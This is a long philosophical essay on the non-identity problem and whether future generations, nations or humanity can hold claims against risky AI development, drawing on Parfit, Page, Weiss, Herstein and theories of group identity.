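# Future generations, nations and humanity as holders of claims over AI risk

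## The non-identity problem and claims over AI risk

The non-identity problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about choices that affect future people and also determine which people will exist. Someone living long after a damaging policy may have a worse life than people would have had under a better policy, but that particular person would never have lived under the better policy. If their life is still worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off or what they could complain about. Philosophers worked the problem out around 1980, mostly with energy, natural resources and childbearing in mind. It applies equally to decisions about how quickly to develop powerful artificial intelligence (AI). These decisions may do damage generations later, and in the meantime they will greatly change who meets whom and therefore who is born.

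One reply to the non-identity problem is that the complaint may belong to a group rather than to individuals, since a nation outlives its members and humanity outlives its nations. How much this reply achieves depends on exactly why the complaint fails for individuals.

### How a policy changes who exists

Each person grew from one egg and one sperm cell, and neither kind of cell lasts long. If a couple conceives a month later, or even moments later, a different pair of cells will almost certainly meet and a different child will result. Even small events can therefore change who is born. Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) gives the example of the British miners' strike of 1974, which closed television down an hour early and so altered the timing of thousands of conceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission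 finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist otherwise. These changes compound, because each different person goes on to have different children. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

In Parfit's depletion case, a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and may make it much worse afterwards, though still well worth living. The problem is that everyone alive in that later period exists only because the community chose depletion. To complain about the choice, they would have to say that the community should have done something else, in which case they would never have lived.

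The non-identity problem arises when a choice affects who will exist, not merely because its victims lie in the future. Parfit also imagined a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands. Checking the tank would plausibly not have changed who was born, so the technician has made those people worse off, and the objection is obvious. A community might instead choose an energy policy that raises living standards a little and is safe for two centuries but carries a risk after that. If the policy leads to a similar catastrophe, the victims would not have existed under a safer policy.

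Parfit thought the objection to the risky policy was just as strong, and denied that wrongs require victims. He therefore had to rely on the principle that an outcome is bad when the people in it are worse off than the people who would have lived instead, and he admitted that he had no adequate reply to anyone who rejected that principle.

### Claim, harm, wrong and risk

A *claim* is something owed to a particular holder, and failing to honour it wrongs that holder. An act can therefore be wrong without wronging anyone. This is roughly Parfit's view of the risky policy, and it implies that nobody has a claim against the policy.

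Harm ordinarily involves a comparison. On one version, an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than before; on another, only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the agent not acted towards them at all. Both versions apply only to people whose existence does not depend on the act. Some philosophers therefore add a threshold notion, on which an act can harm a person by bringing them into existence below some standard of decent life, even if they could not have had a better one.

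An act can harm someone without wronging them, and the reverse is also possible. In Parfit's example, a surgeon scars an unconscious patient's face to save the patient's sight, which harms the patient but does not wrong them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* recounts the philosopher James Woodward's example of the reverse. A ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal wronged Smith even though it saved Smith's life.

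*Risk imposition* means exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. We usually blame people for what they could foresee. In another of Parfit's examples, a drunk driver hits you and you lose a leg, but the injury later keeps you out of a war in which you would have died. The driver is still to blame because they could not have known that. People who understand the non-identity problem, by contrast, know in advance that the risky policy will not be worse for those it later injures.

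Owing compensation is also different from having a reason to do good. A government may have excellent reasons to fund medicine for people in the next century, but it can weigh those reasons against other good causes, and nobody can demand the money as their due. Compensation is owed to whoever was wronged, and generosity to someone else does not replace it. Slavery terribly wronged the people who were enslaved, whether or not their descendants can claim compensation. Some philosophers doubt that the descendants can, because they would not exist without that history, but many others disagree.

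### Four beliefs that cannot all be true

The political theorist Edward Page (1999), in *Intergenerational Justice and Climate Change*, recast the depletion case as a choice of climate policy. His Depletion Policy continues high greenhouse gas emissions and offers later people nothing to offset them. His Conservation Policy restricts emissions and invests in such things as coastal protection. Page drew out four beliefs, each attractive alone, that cannot all be true:

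- **A.** Adopting the Depletion Policy is wrong.
- **B.** For an act to be wrong, there must be some particular person whom it harms or disadvantages.
- **C.** To harm or disadvantage someone, an act must leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- **D.** The people who live under Depletion would not have existed without it.

Some philosophers give up A. David Boonin holds that choices of this kind are not wrong, and that people think otherwise because they mistake a very unusual case for the ordinary one, in which a low quality of life is a sign that somebody has been made worse off. His explanation would be more convincing if the intuition that these choices are wrong faded once people saw the distinction, but many who have understood it for decades still have the intuition. David Heyd holds that the categories of wrong and permissible do not apply to such choices.

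Giving up B is more common. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, implies that Depletion is wrong even if it has no victim, but it doesn't identify anyone who holds a claim. It also seems to imply that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

Another way to drop B is to keep the claimant but argue that an act can violate a person's rights without harming them. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not otherwise have existed, but surely the child has a right not to be enslaved. This argument may prove too much, because an enslaved couple with no means of escape would violate the same right by having a child, and it is hard to believe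 that they act wrongly.

Those who reject C use the threshold notion of harm, or something close to it. Elizabeth Harman, for instance, argues that causing a person pain, disease or disability harms them even if they could not otherwise have existed. On this view, later individuals have a real complaint if a catastrophe leaves them in misery, but a much weaker one if they are only poorer than other people would have been, because a plausible threshold is well below prosperity.

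D has fewer opponents, and Page set aside the option of revising it. One approach is to say that a child from different cells could still have been the same child. Another, from Melinda Roberts, appeals to probability. Before the choice, any given person's chance of existing was tiny under either policy. If those chances were equal and the good policy offered that person a better life, it was the better prospect for them. The bad policy was not strictly necessary for their existence, since the same cells could have met under the good one. The argument is ingenious but contested, and it requires a person to object to a policy as a poor prospect for them even though that policy in fact led to their existence.

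Page proposed altering B rather than discarding it, so that an act can be wrong because of what it does to a particular person *or group*. He called this the group-centred view. It implies that a group may be able to make the complaint even though no individual can.

### Fast and Slow

Suppose a country's AI developers can proceed in one of two ways. Under Fast, they build more capable systems as quickly as they can, with a 5% chance of catastrophe. Under Slow, they wait for better safeguards at each stage, and the chance is 1%. These figures are illustrative. Fast also brings medical advances and higher incomes some years sooner, so people alive now stand to gain from it. After a century, nobody alive under one option would have existed under the other.

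The choice between Fast and Slow resembles Parfit's risky policy case more than his depletion case, because the bad result is only a possibility. If a hundred countries chose Fast, we would expect about five catastrophes, compared with one if they all chose Slow. People in the other ninety-five would look back on a risk that had not led to catastrophe.

People who are alive when the developers choose have an ordinary complaint if Fast goes badly for them, and the non-identity problem does not weaken it. The problem concerns people who come into existence later, and their position depends on which of four things happens.

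| Outcome | Individuals a century later | The community | Obstacle to a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Exist, perhaps prosperously | Continues | No damage has occurred, only exposure to risk |
| Poorer community | Exist, with worse lives than others would have had under Slow | Continues in a worse condition | Each individual owes their existence to Fast |
| Destroyed community | Exist, dispersed among other peoples | Has ended | Each individual owes their existence to Fast, and the group is no longer there to complain |
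| Human extinction | None | Has ended | Nobody is left to complain |

The non-identity problem applies twice to people in the poorer community. They would not have existed under Slow, and because a catastrophe itself disrupts marriages and conceptions, they would not have existed under Fast without the catastrophe either.

### Why extinction is a different problem

In a non-identity case, a person exists who cannot say that the choice made their life worse, whereas after extinction there is no later person. The missing generations are merely possible people, and it is implausible that merely possible people have a right to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intergenerational justice explains that one can hold that future people will have rights without accepting a right to exist.

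An answer to the non-identity problem need not help with extinction. Extinction would leave no later people, so none could fall below a threshold of harm or ever hold a right that is violated. Parfit's own comparative principle would not apply either, because he restricted it to cases in which the same number of people would live either way. Jan Narveson's remark that morality favours "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people" suggests that the missing generations are no loss to anyone, however happy they would have been. Total utilitarianism does count their absence as an enormous loss, but one that nobody suffers and for which nobody could be compensated.

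Extinction kills the people alive at the time. Those who were already alive when the developers chose Fast can object in the ordinary way, but those conceived since then face the non-identity problem. Neither group's complaint covers the people who would have lived in the following centuries.

### Acknowledged risks and proposals to share the gains

AI developers also describe the stakes in these terms. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) called the risks of superintelligent systems, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, "potentially catastrophic". A year later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable such systems become relative to people. They wanted to preserve, among other things, "humanity's control over its own future", which is most naturally understood as a collective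 possession.

Some of the same companies have proposed sharing the AI windfall, the very large profits or wealth that advanced AI may produce. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper warned of job losses and loss of control and, The Decoder reported, proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, has urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Under *The Intelligence Dividend*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a firm would begin to share its profits once they passed 0.25% of gross world product, about $275 billion a year, and the share would rise to 25% above 1% of gross world product.

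The case for these schemes rests mainly on economic disruption and concentrated wealth. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* comes closer to treating the payment as a debt, since it defends an AI tax partly as compensation for labour and data that companies took without consent. But the tax would not compensate people for having been put in danger. The strict liability that Tsalidis (2026) recommends in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* would not do so either, because developers would pay only if their systems caused a catastrophe, and so would pay nothing in the ninety-five lucky cases under Fast.

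### The group-based argument

For later generations to hold a claim over the choice of Fast, somebody has to hold it whose existence does not depend on that choice. The group-based argument nominates the community, in four premises:

1. The same community exists whether its developers choose Fast or Slow.
2. That community has interests of its own, beyond the interests of its members.
3. Choosing Fast sets those interests back or endangers them.
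4. Setting back or endangering a community's interests without justification wrongs the community.

If Fast also lacks a justification, it follows that the developers wrong the community by choosing it.

The first premise addresses the non-identity problem. Page pointed out that nations typically outlive their members many times over, though he conceded that the problem returns wherever the group itself would not exist without the policy. Many people will doubt the second premise, especially those who hold that only individuals ultimately matter morally. In the third, "sets back" fits the poorer community, but if no catastrophe comes, the argument depends on "endangers" alone. The phrase "without justification" also leaves the developers considerable room to defend their actions. The community that bears the extra four percentage points of risk also gets the medicines and the income early,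 and a community already in serious danger from disease or a hostile neighbour might have good reason to accept the extra risk.

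## Future generations as a class with rights of its own

Future generations may be a claimant that stays the same no matter who is born, and environmental lawyers have long invoked them. The phrase "future generations" has appeared in international declarations since at least the 1972 Stockholm Declaration on the Human Environment, but most people who use it probably don't ask what it refers to. The answer matters for a claim over AI risk because, on some readings, future generations are the same whether developers choose Fast or Slow, and on others they are not.

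### What the phrase can refer to

The legal philosopher Ori Herstein (2009) pointed out in *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations* that people switch between quite different uses of the phrase "future generations", often without noticing. The table lists the uses relevant to Fast and Slow.

| What the phrase refers to | Example | Under Fast and Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Particular people | The individuals who will in fact be alive in 2150 | Different people |
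| A birth cohort, taken as a group | Everyone born between 2120 and 2140 | Same dates, different members |
| Whoever fits a description | "The people of 2150" | Same description, different people |
| A type of person | Anyone who inherits the results of today's AI policy | Same type, different instances |
| A later stage of an enduring community | Portugal in 2150 | Same community, if it survives |

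A description such as "the people of 2150", like "the winner of the next election", picks out different people depending on what happens. A type is a set of properties that any number of individuals may have. The two ideas are closely related, and Herstein treats "the next two generations" as naming two types, each defined by when its instances will live.

Writers also disagree about how far ahead "future generations" extends. Some mean only people who will come into existence after everyone now alive has died. Burns Weston (2008), in *Climate Change and Intergenerational Justice*, preferred a nearer horizon for climate policy. He borrowed the sociologist Elise Boulding's "two-hundred year present", which runs from the birth of today's centenarians to the hundredth birthday of today's babies. He also counted living children, because they have hardly more say over their future than the unborn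 do. This definition may motivate people to act, but it groups children with people conceived after the developers choose. The non-identity problem does not affect the children's complaint, and the grouping can make it look as though the people conceived later have the same complaint.

### Weiss's theory of generational rights

Edith Brown Weiss, an American professor of international law, gave the fullest defence of future generations' rights as a class in her book *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). Even a critic, Paul Barresi, in *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations* (1997), called it the most comprehensive and important scholarly work on the legal side of the subject.

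Weiss treats all generations as partners in using and caring for the Earth. To find fair terms for the partnership, she adapts political philosopher John Rawls's question of what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. She imagines a generation that does not know when in history it will live. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (Weiss, 2008) explains that such a generation would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as every other generation does, and to be free to use it. Each generation must therefore pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it.

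She divides this duty into three principles. *Options* requires a generation to conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, because nobody can predict what later people will value. *Quality* requires the state of the environment to be comparable on balance, so gains can offset some losses. *Access* requires fair access, within and between generations, to what earlier generations left. A generation must also repair damage that its predecessors failed to repair. It owes all this to later generations as a class, whatever the nationality of the people in them.

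The corresponding rights belong first to generations. Weiss, as quoted by Weston, called them "generational rights", which one generation holds in relation to others. Weiss (1990), in *Our Rights and Obligations to Future Generations for the Environment*, compared them to cultural rights, which also extend over time because communities do. Weiss (1997), in *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"*, wrote that the members of a future generation acquire individual rights and obligations once theirs is the living generation. They can then claim access to the environment and must help care for it.

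Weiss acknowledged that she could have spoken only of obligations, without giving future generations rights. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin recognised duties that are not owed to any determinate person, and the philosopher Bryan Norton, who thought that only individuals have rights, proposed general obligations towards the integrity of environmental systems instead. Weiss worried, however, that people who have only obligations may act from noblesse oblige, whereas rights would require them to consider later people's interests from those people's own perspective. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on future generations nevertheless sets out only responsibilities.

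Weiss wrote about natural and cultural resources, not AI. But *For you will still be here tomorrow*, a study of intergenerational equity in law, suggests that awareness of long-term risks may lead courts to apply such doctrines beyond the environment. One version for AI would require each generation to leave the next a world at least as safe as the one it received, and in which people have at least as much control over their own affairs.

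### D'Amato's objection

In a 1990 exchange among international lawyers, Anthony D'Amato's *Do We Owe a Duty to Future Generations to Preserve the Global Environment?* used Parfit's argument against Weiss. Parfit had large policies in mind, but D'Amato drew on chaos theory, which studies systems where tiny differences grow into large ones, to argue that any environmental intervention would change who is born. On this argument, if we act to protect the people of the distant future, we ensure that other people live instead.

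Weiss replied that virtually every government and business decision affects the composition of future generations. This seems to widen the problem, and she told D'Amato that he could have made his own case more strongly. He answered that most decisions can be judged on other grounds. A factory that poisons its neighbours' water does wrong regardless of how it affects the population of the next century. His objection applies to a policy whose only moral justification is that it will benefit future generations, because such a policy, he wrote, "destroys the very persons you claim to protect".

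According to D'Amato, Weiss and another contributor, Lothar Gündling, also replied that they were talking about the rights of groups, so the composition of the group did not matter very much. Weiss's standard fits this reply, because an inspector could compare the planet's condition in 2150 with its condition today without knowing who is alive then. D'Amato asked readers to imagine that every member of group A is wiped out and replaced by someone else, and left them to decide whether group A has been preserved.

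The phrase "wiped out" is misleading, because the people who would have lived under Fast never come to exist under Slow, so Slow does not kill them. The idea of a group that could have had entirely different members is not odd either. An orchestra would plausibly have been the same orchestra if its founders had hired other players, because it would still have had its charter, name and hall. But D'Amato's question is harder to answer for a generation. The people of 2150 under Fast and the people of 2150 under Slow would be entirely different people, and a generation has no charter or institutions of its own, so the two populations have only the date in common as generations.

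Weston was more confident than D'Amato's question allows. He granted that Parfit's argument has some validity for unborn individuals, and possibly even for groups, but saw "no merit" in applying it to whole generations, barring a wildly improbable chain of cataclysms. He also thought it reasonable to treat the existence of future generations as certain, outside nuclear catastrophe and philosophers' thought experiments. It is certain enough that some people will be alive in 2150 if nothing terrible happens, but this shows only that the description "future generation" will apply to somebody, not that the same holder of rights will exist whatever we do. We also cannot set cataclysm aside in the case of AI, because it is the risk that the claim is about.

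### A contract among the living

Barresi, a former environmental lawyer, objected to Weiss on different grounds. He read her generational rights as resting on a contract between generations and thought no such contract could be valid. In the common law, a promise normally binds only if each side gives something. If the living promise to use the Earth sustainably and a future generation merely promises to accept the benefit, the future generation gives nothing in return. If it instead promises to treat its own successors equally well, it does give something, but people who are not yet born cannot make contracts.

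Barresi's alternative was a contract among people now alive. Each wants their descendants to have enough, but cannot be sure of this unless everyone else holds back too. They therefore have reason to exchange promises, with later people as *third-party beneficiaries* (people a contract is meant to benefit though they are not parties to it). Barresi wanted each country to make its own contract, because a weak state cannot safely enforce one against a strong state. He also argued that the Western democracies would have to pay for much of any solution, that their legal traditions favour individual rights, and that people care more about those they see as kin.

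The technical objection is weaker than it looks, because Weiss's generation that does not know its place in time is a hypothetical device for showing which terms would be fair. It no more requires competent parties than Rawls's does. In her own reply, Weiss concentrated on culture and politics. She argued that developing countries would soon be major contributors to long-term environmental problems, so the theory also had to appeal to African and Eastern traditions, and an exclusive focus on individual rights might not. She insisted that future generations "should have rights as a class", though living people could still have individual rights. In *Advocacy, Frame, and the Intergenerational Imperative*, Barresi (1998) responded that countries with more communal traditions could base their own contracts on group rights, even intergenerational ones, without damage to his scheme. By then, much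 of the dispute was about what governments would accept rather than who holds the claim.

Barresi's contract gives a clear but limited answer. If the citizens of a country have promised one another to choose Slow, and the developers among them choose Fast, the developers wrong their fellow citizens, whether or not anyone can solve the non-identity problem. But suppose all the citizens prefer the early medicines and release one another from the promise. Then no living person can complain that a promise to them has been broken. If later people can still complain, the contract must have given them rights of their own, which again raises the question of which people those are.

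Weiss's theory has a similar difficulty when group rights become individual ones. A person alive in 2150 may well have a right against their contemporaries to a fair share of whatever is left, but their complaint about Fast is against people who lived long before them. If they make that complaint as an individual, the usual reply is that they would not exist without Fast. The claim therefore has to belong to the generation as a group.

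### Herstein on "everyone alive"

Herstein argues that a generation cannot do this. He accepts that some groups matter morally. A group may matter because it gives its members such things as a language, a sense of belonging, security or the results of joint work. It may also matter in itself, and here he cites Charles Taylor and Joseph Raz. Taylor holds that some goods, such as certain kinds of art, exist and make sense only within a particular culture, so the culture is more than a means to them. Raz holds that some social goods, such as an adequate range of ways to live, are part of what an autonomous life consists in.

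Calling people members of the same generation means only that they are alive at the same time, and Herstein compares this grouping to the group of people who eat tomatoes. He writes that people do not "group, act, create, identify, or live in generations", but in nations, religions, families, unions and clubs. He allows that globalisation may one day give generations more content.

Named generations are the obvious counterexamples, but the "Free Love Generation" of the 1960s and 1970s was a cultural movement of young people, not everyone born between two dates. Someone may be proud to have belonged to it, and its success may have mattered to them. But Herstein points out that most people who were young in those decades did not belong, because members had to live in certain places, like certain music and take part in the counterculture. The movement's importance to its members is therefore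 not evidence that everyone born between two dates matters morally as a group.

Herstein's other argument is that a generation has no interests apart from those of its members. A military unit has interests of its own because it has its own aim, so it can do well by winning a battle even if it loses most of its soldiers. Someone whose community is destroyed may end up better off and still have lost something as a member of it. But if a train breaks down and the delay happens to benefit one passenger, we don't say that this person also suffered a setback as a member of the passengers. Once we know how each passenger has fared, we know how the passengers as a group have fared, and Herstein thinks the same is true of a generation.

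If he is right, Weiss faces a dilemma. On a common theory of rights, which Raz defends, someone has a right to a thing when their interest in it is a sufficient reason to place others under a duty. Either a generation's interest in a safe inheritance is just the sum of the interests of its members, none of whom would have existed under Slow, or the generation has an interest beyond theirs, and it is hard to say what that could be.

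Weiss might answer, closer to what she says, that generations hold rights because of their equal standing in a partnership, not because they have interests of their own. But the partners in her scheme receive a legacy, use it and pass it on, and it is people who do these things. A better reply is that some goods, such as a stable climate or a society's control over its own affairs, are available only collectively. Herstein can account for these goods because he distinguishes *group rights*, which come from a group's own interests, from *collective rights*, which come from many people's combined interests. His example is a future population in which many people live to 150. No one person's need for a pension could justify asking people today to make large sacrifices, but the needs of millions together might. Slowing AI development could be justified in the same way. However, a collective right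 is made entirely of individual interests, so any problem with those interests is also a problem for the right.

### Rights for types of person

Generations might still be useful as a way to describe who will have rights, even if no generation has rights itself. Herstein introduces the idea with the example of shooting an arrow into a crowded wood. You violate a duty to whoever it hits, even though nobody yet knows who that will be, because the victim already exists. But if the arrow takes a hundred years to land, the victim does not exist when you shoot, so it seems that nobody had a right that you not shoot.

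The leading solution relies on the way general rules work. A law that taxes everyone who earns over a million dollars does not name anybody, but applies to each person once they meet that description. Rights for disabled people work in the same way. Rahul Kumar argued in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003) that moral rights also come from general principles and protect types of right-holder. A principle can therefore protect "anyone in the wood when the arrow lands", and the person who is hit a century later has a right as an instance of that type. Weston gives the everyday example of a 99-year ground lease, whose terms provide for whoever occupies the role of tenant. By the end of the lease, the original parties may be dead, and some of the tenants by then were not born when it began.

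Herstein regards types as the most promising way to understand future generations, partly because future people will differ. Someone who preserves Spanish cultural treasures for posterity has a different posterity in mind from someone who negotiates peace in the Middle East. But he doubts that types explain how future people can have rights. A type is an abstraction with no interests, so the right has to belong to the individual who fits it. Under the theory, though, the individual has the right as an instance of the type and not as a particular person. Herstein thinks this assumes that a person is something beyond their properties, whereas a tradition going back to John Locke explains personal identity by properties alone.

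The theory may not need so much metaphysics. A tenant's rights belong to an actual person, who has them because they are the tenant. More seriously, the appeal to types explains how someone who does not yet exist can have a right, but it does not by itself show that Fast violates that right, because this person would never have existed under Slow.

### "Whoever will live" and a given person

Caspar Hare's *Voices from Another World* (2007) offers a way to compare the two policies despite this. Hare distinguishes making things worse *de dicto*, for whoever fits a description, from making things worse *de re*, for a given individual. If a football club replaces its coach with a worse one, the club's coach is now worse *de dicto*, although no individual coach has got worse.

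Applied to AI policy, the distinction makes it possible to compare prospects. Suppose that, on some scale of how well people live, the people of 2150 would average 80 if there were no catastrophe and 40 after a catastrophe that left survivors. Suppose also that the early gains from Fast have faded by then. With a 5% chance of catastrophe under Fast and 1% under Slow, their expected score is

Fast: 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 78

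Slow: 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 40 = 79.6

Fast is therefore the worse prospect for "the people of 2150", although it does not leave any particular individual worse off. If Fast left populations that escaped catastrophe just two points better off, its expected score would be 79.9 and the order would reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that present decisions affect how many people will exist as well as which ones. The description "the people of 2150" does not settle whether to compare averages or totals.

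Even if Fast is clearly worse *de dicto*, it does not follow that anybody has a claim. Suppose a head teacher changes a school's admissions rules and cuts its teaching budget. Next year's pupils will have worse lessons than next year's pupils would otherwise have had, but the new rules bring in different children, each of whom would have gone to an even worse school. The head has surely failed at part of the job, which is to look after next year's pupils whoever they turn out to be. But a pupil can complain on their own behalf only if the school owes its pupils a certain standard of teaching and that pupil receives less. Otherwise, the pupil can say only that other children would have had better lessons.

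A description that fits different people can therefore identify who has a claim, but it cannot supply the claim's content. Weiss's theory supplies some of that content, which is more useful here than her idea that the generation itself is the holder. Each person in 2150 could say that people in their position were entitled to a world no worse than the one the developers' generation received. This claim makes no comparison with what would have happened to them under Slow. It still faces the same objection as the claim of Kavka's slave child. Nobody could have honoured the right for this particular person, since under Slow they would not have existed.

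The standard also permits large losses. Suppose that under Slow, people in 2150 would have been three times as rich as people today, but under Fast, a catastrophe leaves them about as rich as people today, in a world that is otherwise no worse. They have lost nothing that Weiss's rule guarantees. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody fits the description. Herstein says explicitly that making a type worse off wrongs no one until an actual person exists as an instance of it.

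Some descriptions of future people refer to a group that already exists, such as Herstein's examples of future generations of the Cherokee Nation and of Americans. Unlike the people of 2150, the Cherokee Nation exists when the developers choose, and Herstein's argument against generations gives no reason to deny that it has interests of its own. It could therefore have a claim before any future members are born, provided that the nation later damaged is the same one that was exposed to the risk.

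## When a community remains the same community

A century after developers choose between Fast and Slow, the Cherokee Nation's citizens will all be different people, and its government, language and territory may have changed too. It is not obvious what would make it the same nation.

### Sameness over time and across choices

Whether a community in 2150 is the same one that existed a century earlier is a separate question from whether it would have existed if AI developers had chosen differently. The Métis of Canada, who trace their origins to marriages between Indigenous women and European fur traders, have been the same people for some two centuries, but they would not exist if there had been no fur trade.

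The group-based argument works only if the same community would exist under either policy. Suppose Fast draws workers from many countries to a new industrial region, and their descendants become a self-governing people. That people may be unmistakably the same in 2150 as it was in 2080, but it cannot claim that Fast left it worse off, because it would never have existed under Slow. Likewise, each of us is one person from birth to death, but that does not show that we would have been born under another policy.

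Page's point about how long nations last does not by itself show whether a nation's existence depended on a particular event, since a nation can last a thousand years and still owe its existence to one battle.

Longevity does help when the community already exists at the time of the choice. Suppose a ten-year-old girl could go to either of two schools. She might become a surgeon at one or a nun at the other, but she would be the same person either way, because both possible women were once that girl. Likewise, if today's nation would survive to 2150 under both Fast and Slow, the same nation would exist in both cases. Whether an existing community would be the same community under either choice therefore depends on whether it would survive under both.

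We can compare how a community fares under Slow and Fast even if it would not survive under both. Suppose that under Slow a small nation would have merged peacefully into its neighbour in 2100, whereas under Fast it is still there in 2150, independent and poor. The non-identity problem arises for a group only if it would never have existed under one of the options, and this nation existed before anyone chose between them. We may struggle to say whether a longer but poorer existence is worse for the nation, but we face similar questions about patients whose treatment prolongs their lives.

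In one of Page's examples, the elders of a Pacific island state meet late in the twenty-first century to take stock of climate change. The sea has covered part of the island, farming has partly collapsed, and only a small percentage of the former population remains. People have abandoned many inherited practices. Page held that various island groups and associations would have existed whichever climate policy earlier generations chose, and this is surely right, because such groups existed long before the policy. But we can doubt whether the few people left, or the many who moved to the mainland, are still the same community.

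### What makes a later community the same one

A country continues to exist when people are born or die, so a community can remain the same without keeping the same members. In *What Collectives Are*, David Copp (1984) allowed for such changes by treating a collective as a sum of stages of people's lives, joined by what he called a unity relation. A court, for example, would be made up of each judge's years on the bench, and the relation might be that each judge took over a seat from another. Copp conceded that this view departs from common sense, but thought that any adequate account would have to.

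The proposal easily explains how a group can change its members over time, but it has more trouble explaining how the same group could have had different members if a different choice had been made. If a sum could not have had different parts, a nation made up of the people who live under Fast cannot be the nation that other people would have made up under Slow. A defender could say that "the nation" means whatever the relation joins together, much as the Thames would have been the same river with different water. We would still need to know which relation unites a nation.

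The most obvious candidate for what makes a community the same over time is causal continuity. Parents teach their children, officials train their successors, and each stage of the community grows out of the last. Some continuity of this kind is probably necessary, but it cannot be enough, because France, Spain and Romania all grew partly out of the Roman Empire and none of them is the same community as the empire.

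Institutions give a more definite test of whether a community remains the same, but the test is sometimes too strict. In the *Politics*, Aristotle discussed new regimes that refused to honour contracts on the grounds that the tyrant had made them, not the city. He thought that a city with a new constitution was a different city, just as a tragic chorus and a comic one are different even when the performers are the same. He added that whether the city should honour its contracts was a separate question. Few people would now apply his view to nations. France has had several monarchies, two empires and five republics since 1789, and we still think of it as the same nation.

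A nation can evidently also survive losing its state, territory or culture for a time, if the other two remain. Poland had no independent state between 1795 and 1918, but Poles kept a language, a literature and a church, and when a state returned it was recognisably theirs. Its borders then moved a long way west in 1945.

Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, combined several of these tests. He thought a group's identity over time depends largely on similarities and causal connections between the earlier and later group, although nobody can say exactly how much of either is necessary. Memory, self-perception and the perceptions of outsiders matter too, so people partly create a group's identity as well as discovering it. The facts limit what they can create, and a group cannot become the heir of a historical people just by admiring them. Herstein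 also counted as members those who join a group without descending from its earlier members.

Australian authorities took Aboriginal children from their families and placed them with white families. Had such a policy succeeded completely, there might have been nobody left who thought of themselves as belonging to the original community. Making memory essential to a community's survival has the ugly consequence that the community would then have ended. That would hardly excuse the policy, since it would have destroyed a community that existed when the policy began.

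The criteria bear differently on different kinds of community.

| Criterion | A state | A people without a state | A diaspora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal continuity | Runs through governments and citizens | Runs through families, schools and customs | Runs along many separate branches |
| Institutions and decision procedures | Usually the main evidence | Strong for some peoples, absent for others | Local congregations and associations, seldom a common body |
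| Territory and culture | Territory matters most | A homeland or language may matter most | Culture may last, often unevenly, without shared territory |
| Memory and self-understanding | Helpful, but a state can survive without much of it | Often essential | Usually the main bond |

These tests should compare each later nation with the nation that existed when the developers chose, rather than compare the two later nations with each other. By 2150, a nation under Fast might have moved to cities, adopted a second language and handed much of its administration to AI systems, whereas under Slow it would have kept its villages and its old ministries. The two might have less in common than Norway and Peru. Both could still be continuations of the original nation, just as the surgeon and the nun are each the same person as the ten-year-old girl, despite having little in common.

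### Organised groups and group agents

In the 1970s, the philosopher Peter French made the importance of institutions more precise by distinguishing *aggregates*, such as a lynch mob, from *conglomerates*, such as a business corporation. An aggregate is just a collection of people, so if its members change, it is a different aggregate. A conglomerate has defined roles, standards of conduct for the people who fill them, and procedures that turn individuals' actions into the organisation's decisions. A corporation can remain the same company even when its shareholders, directors and staff all change.

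French asked which groups we can blame, and he concluded that corporations are moral persons in their own right. His line between corporations and mobs is less sharp than his examples suggest, because a mob may have a leader, a plan and lookouts. We can also wrong someone who cannot deserve blame, such as a baby. A community that fails French's test might therefore still hold a claim, if it has some other way of remaining the same community.

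Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) argues that a group counts as an agent only if it forms something like beliefs and goals, acts on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent. Consistency is hard to achieve by voting. Suppose three councillors agree that their town should build a sea wall if and only if the danger of flooding is serious and the town can afford the wall. Ana thinks that both conditions hold. Ben thinks that the danger is serious but the wall is too expensive, and Carla thinks that the town can afford it but the danger is slight. A majority then believes that the danger is serious, and a majority believes that the wall is affordable, but a majority votes against building it.

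The council's views are inconsistent even though each councillor's are consistent. It can fix this with a procedure. For example, it could vote on the two conditions and accept whatever follows, which would mean building a wall that two of its three members oppose. A group that can do this has judgements that we cannot find by counting its members' opinions on the same question. It also has a reason to treat its past decisions as its own, because its next decisions have to fit with its existing debts and treaties.

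A state is a clear example of an organised group on either account. If the same constitutional order, even with lawful amendments, would last to 2150 under both Fast and Slow, that continuity readily explains why it would be the same state. The same goes for companies and governments that make risky choices about AI, and their continuity affects whether anyone will still be there to answer for those choices.

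Peoples without a sovereign state differ in how organised they are. The Cherokee Nation has a constitution, an elected chief and a council, so it is as organised as most states. The Kurds have political parties and a regional government in Iraq but, like humanity, no body that decides for all of them. List and Pettit allow that some groups, such as nations, can survive a change of members without being agents. This avoids the absurd result that each birth creates a new Kurdish people, which would follow if every group without a common decision procedure were an aggregate. On their view, the Kurds can be the same people in 2150 even if they still have no such procedure, although we would have to establish this from language, descent and memory.

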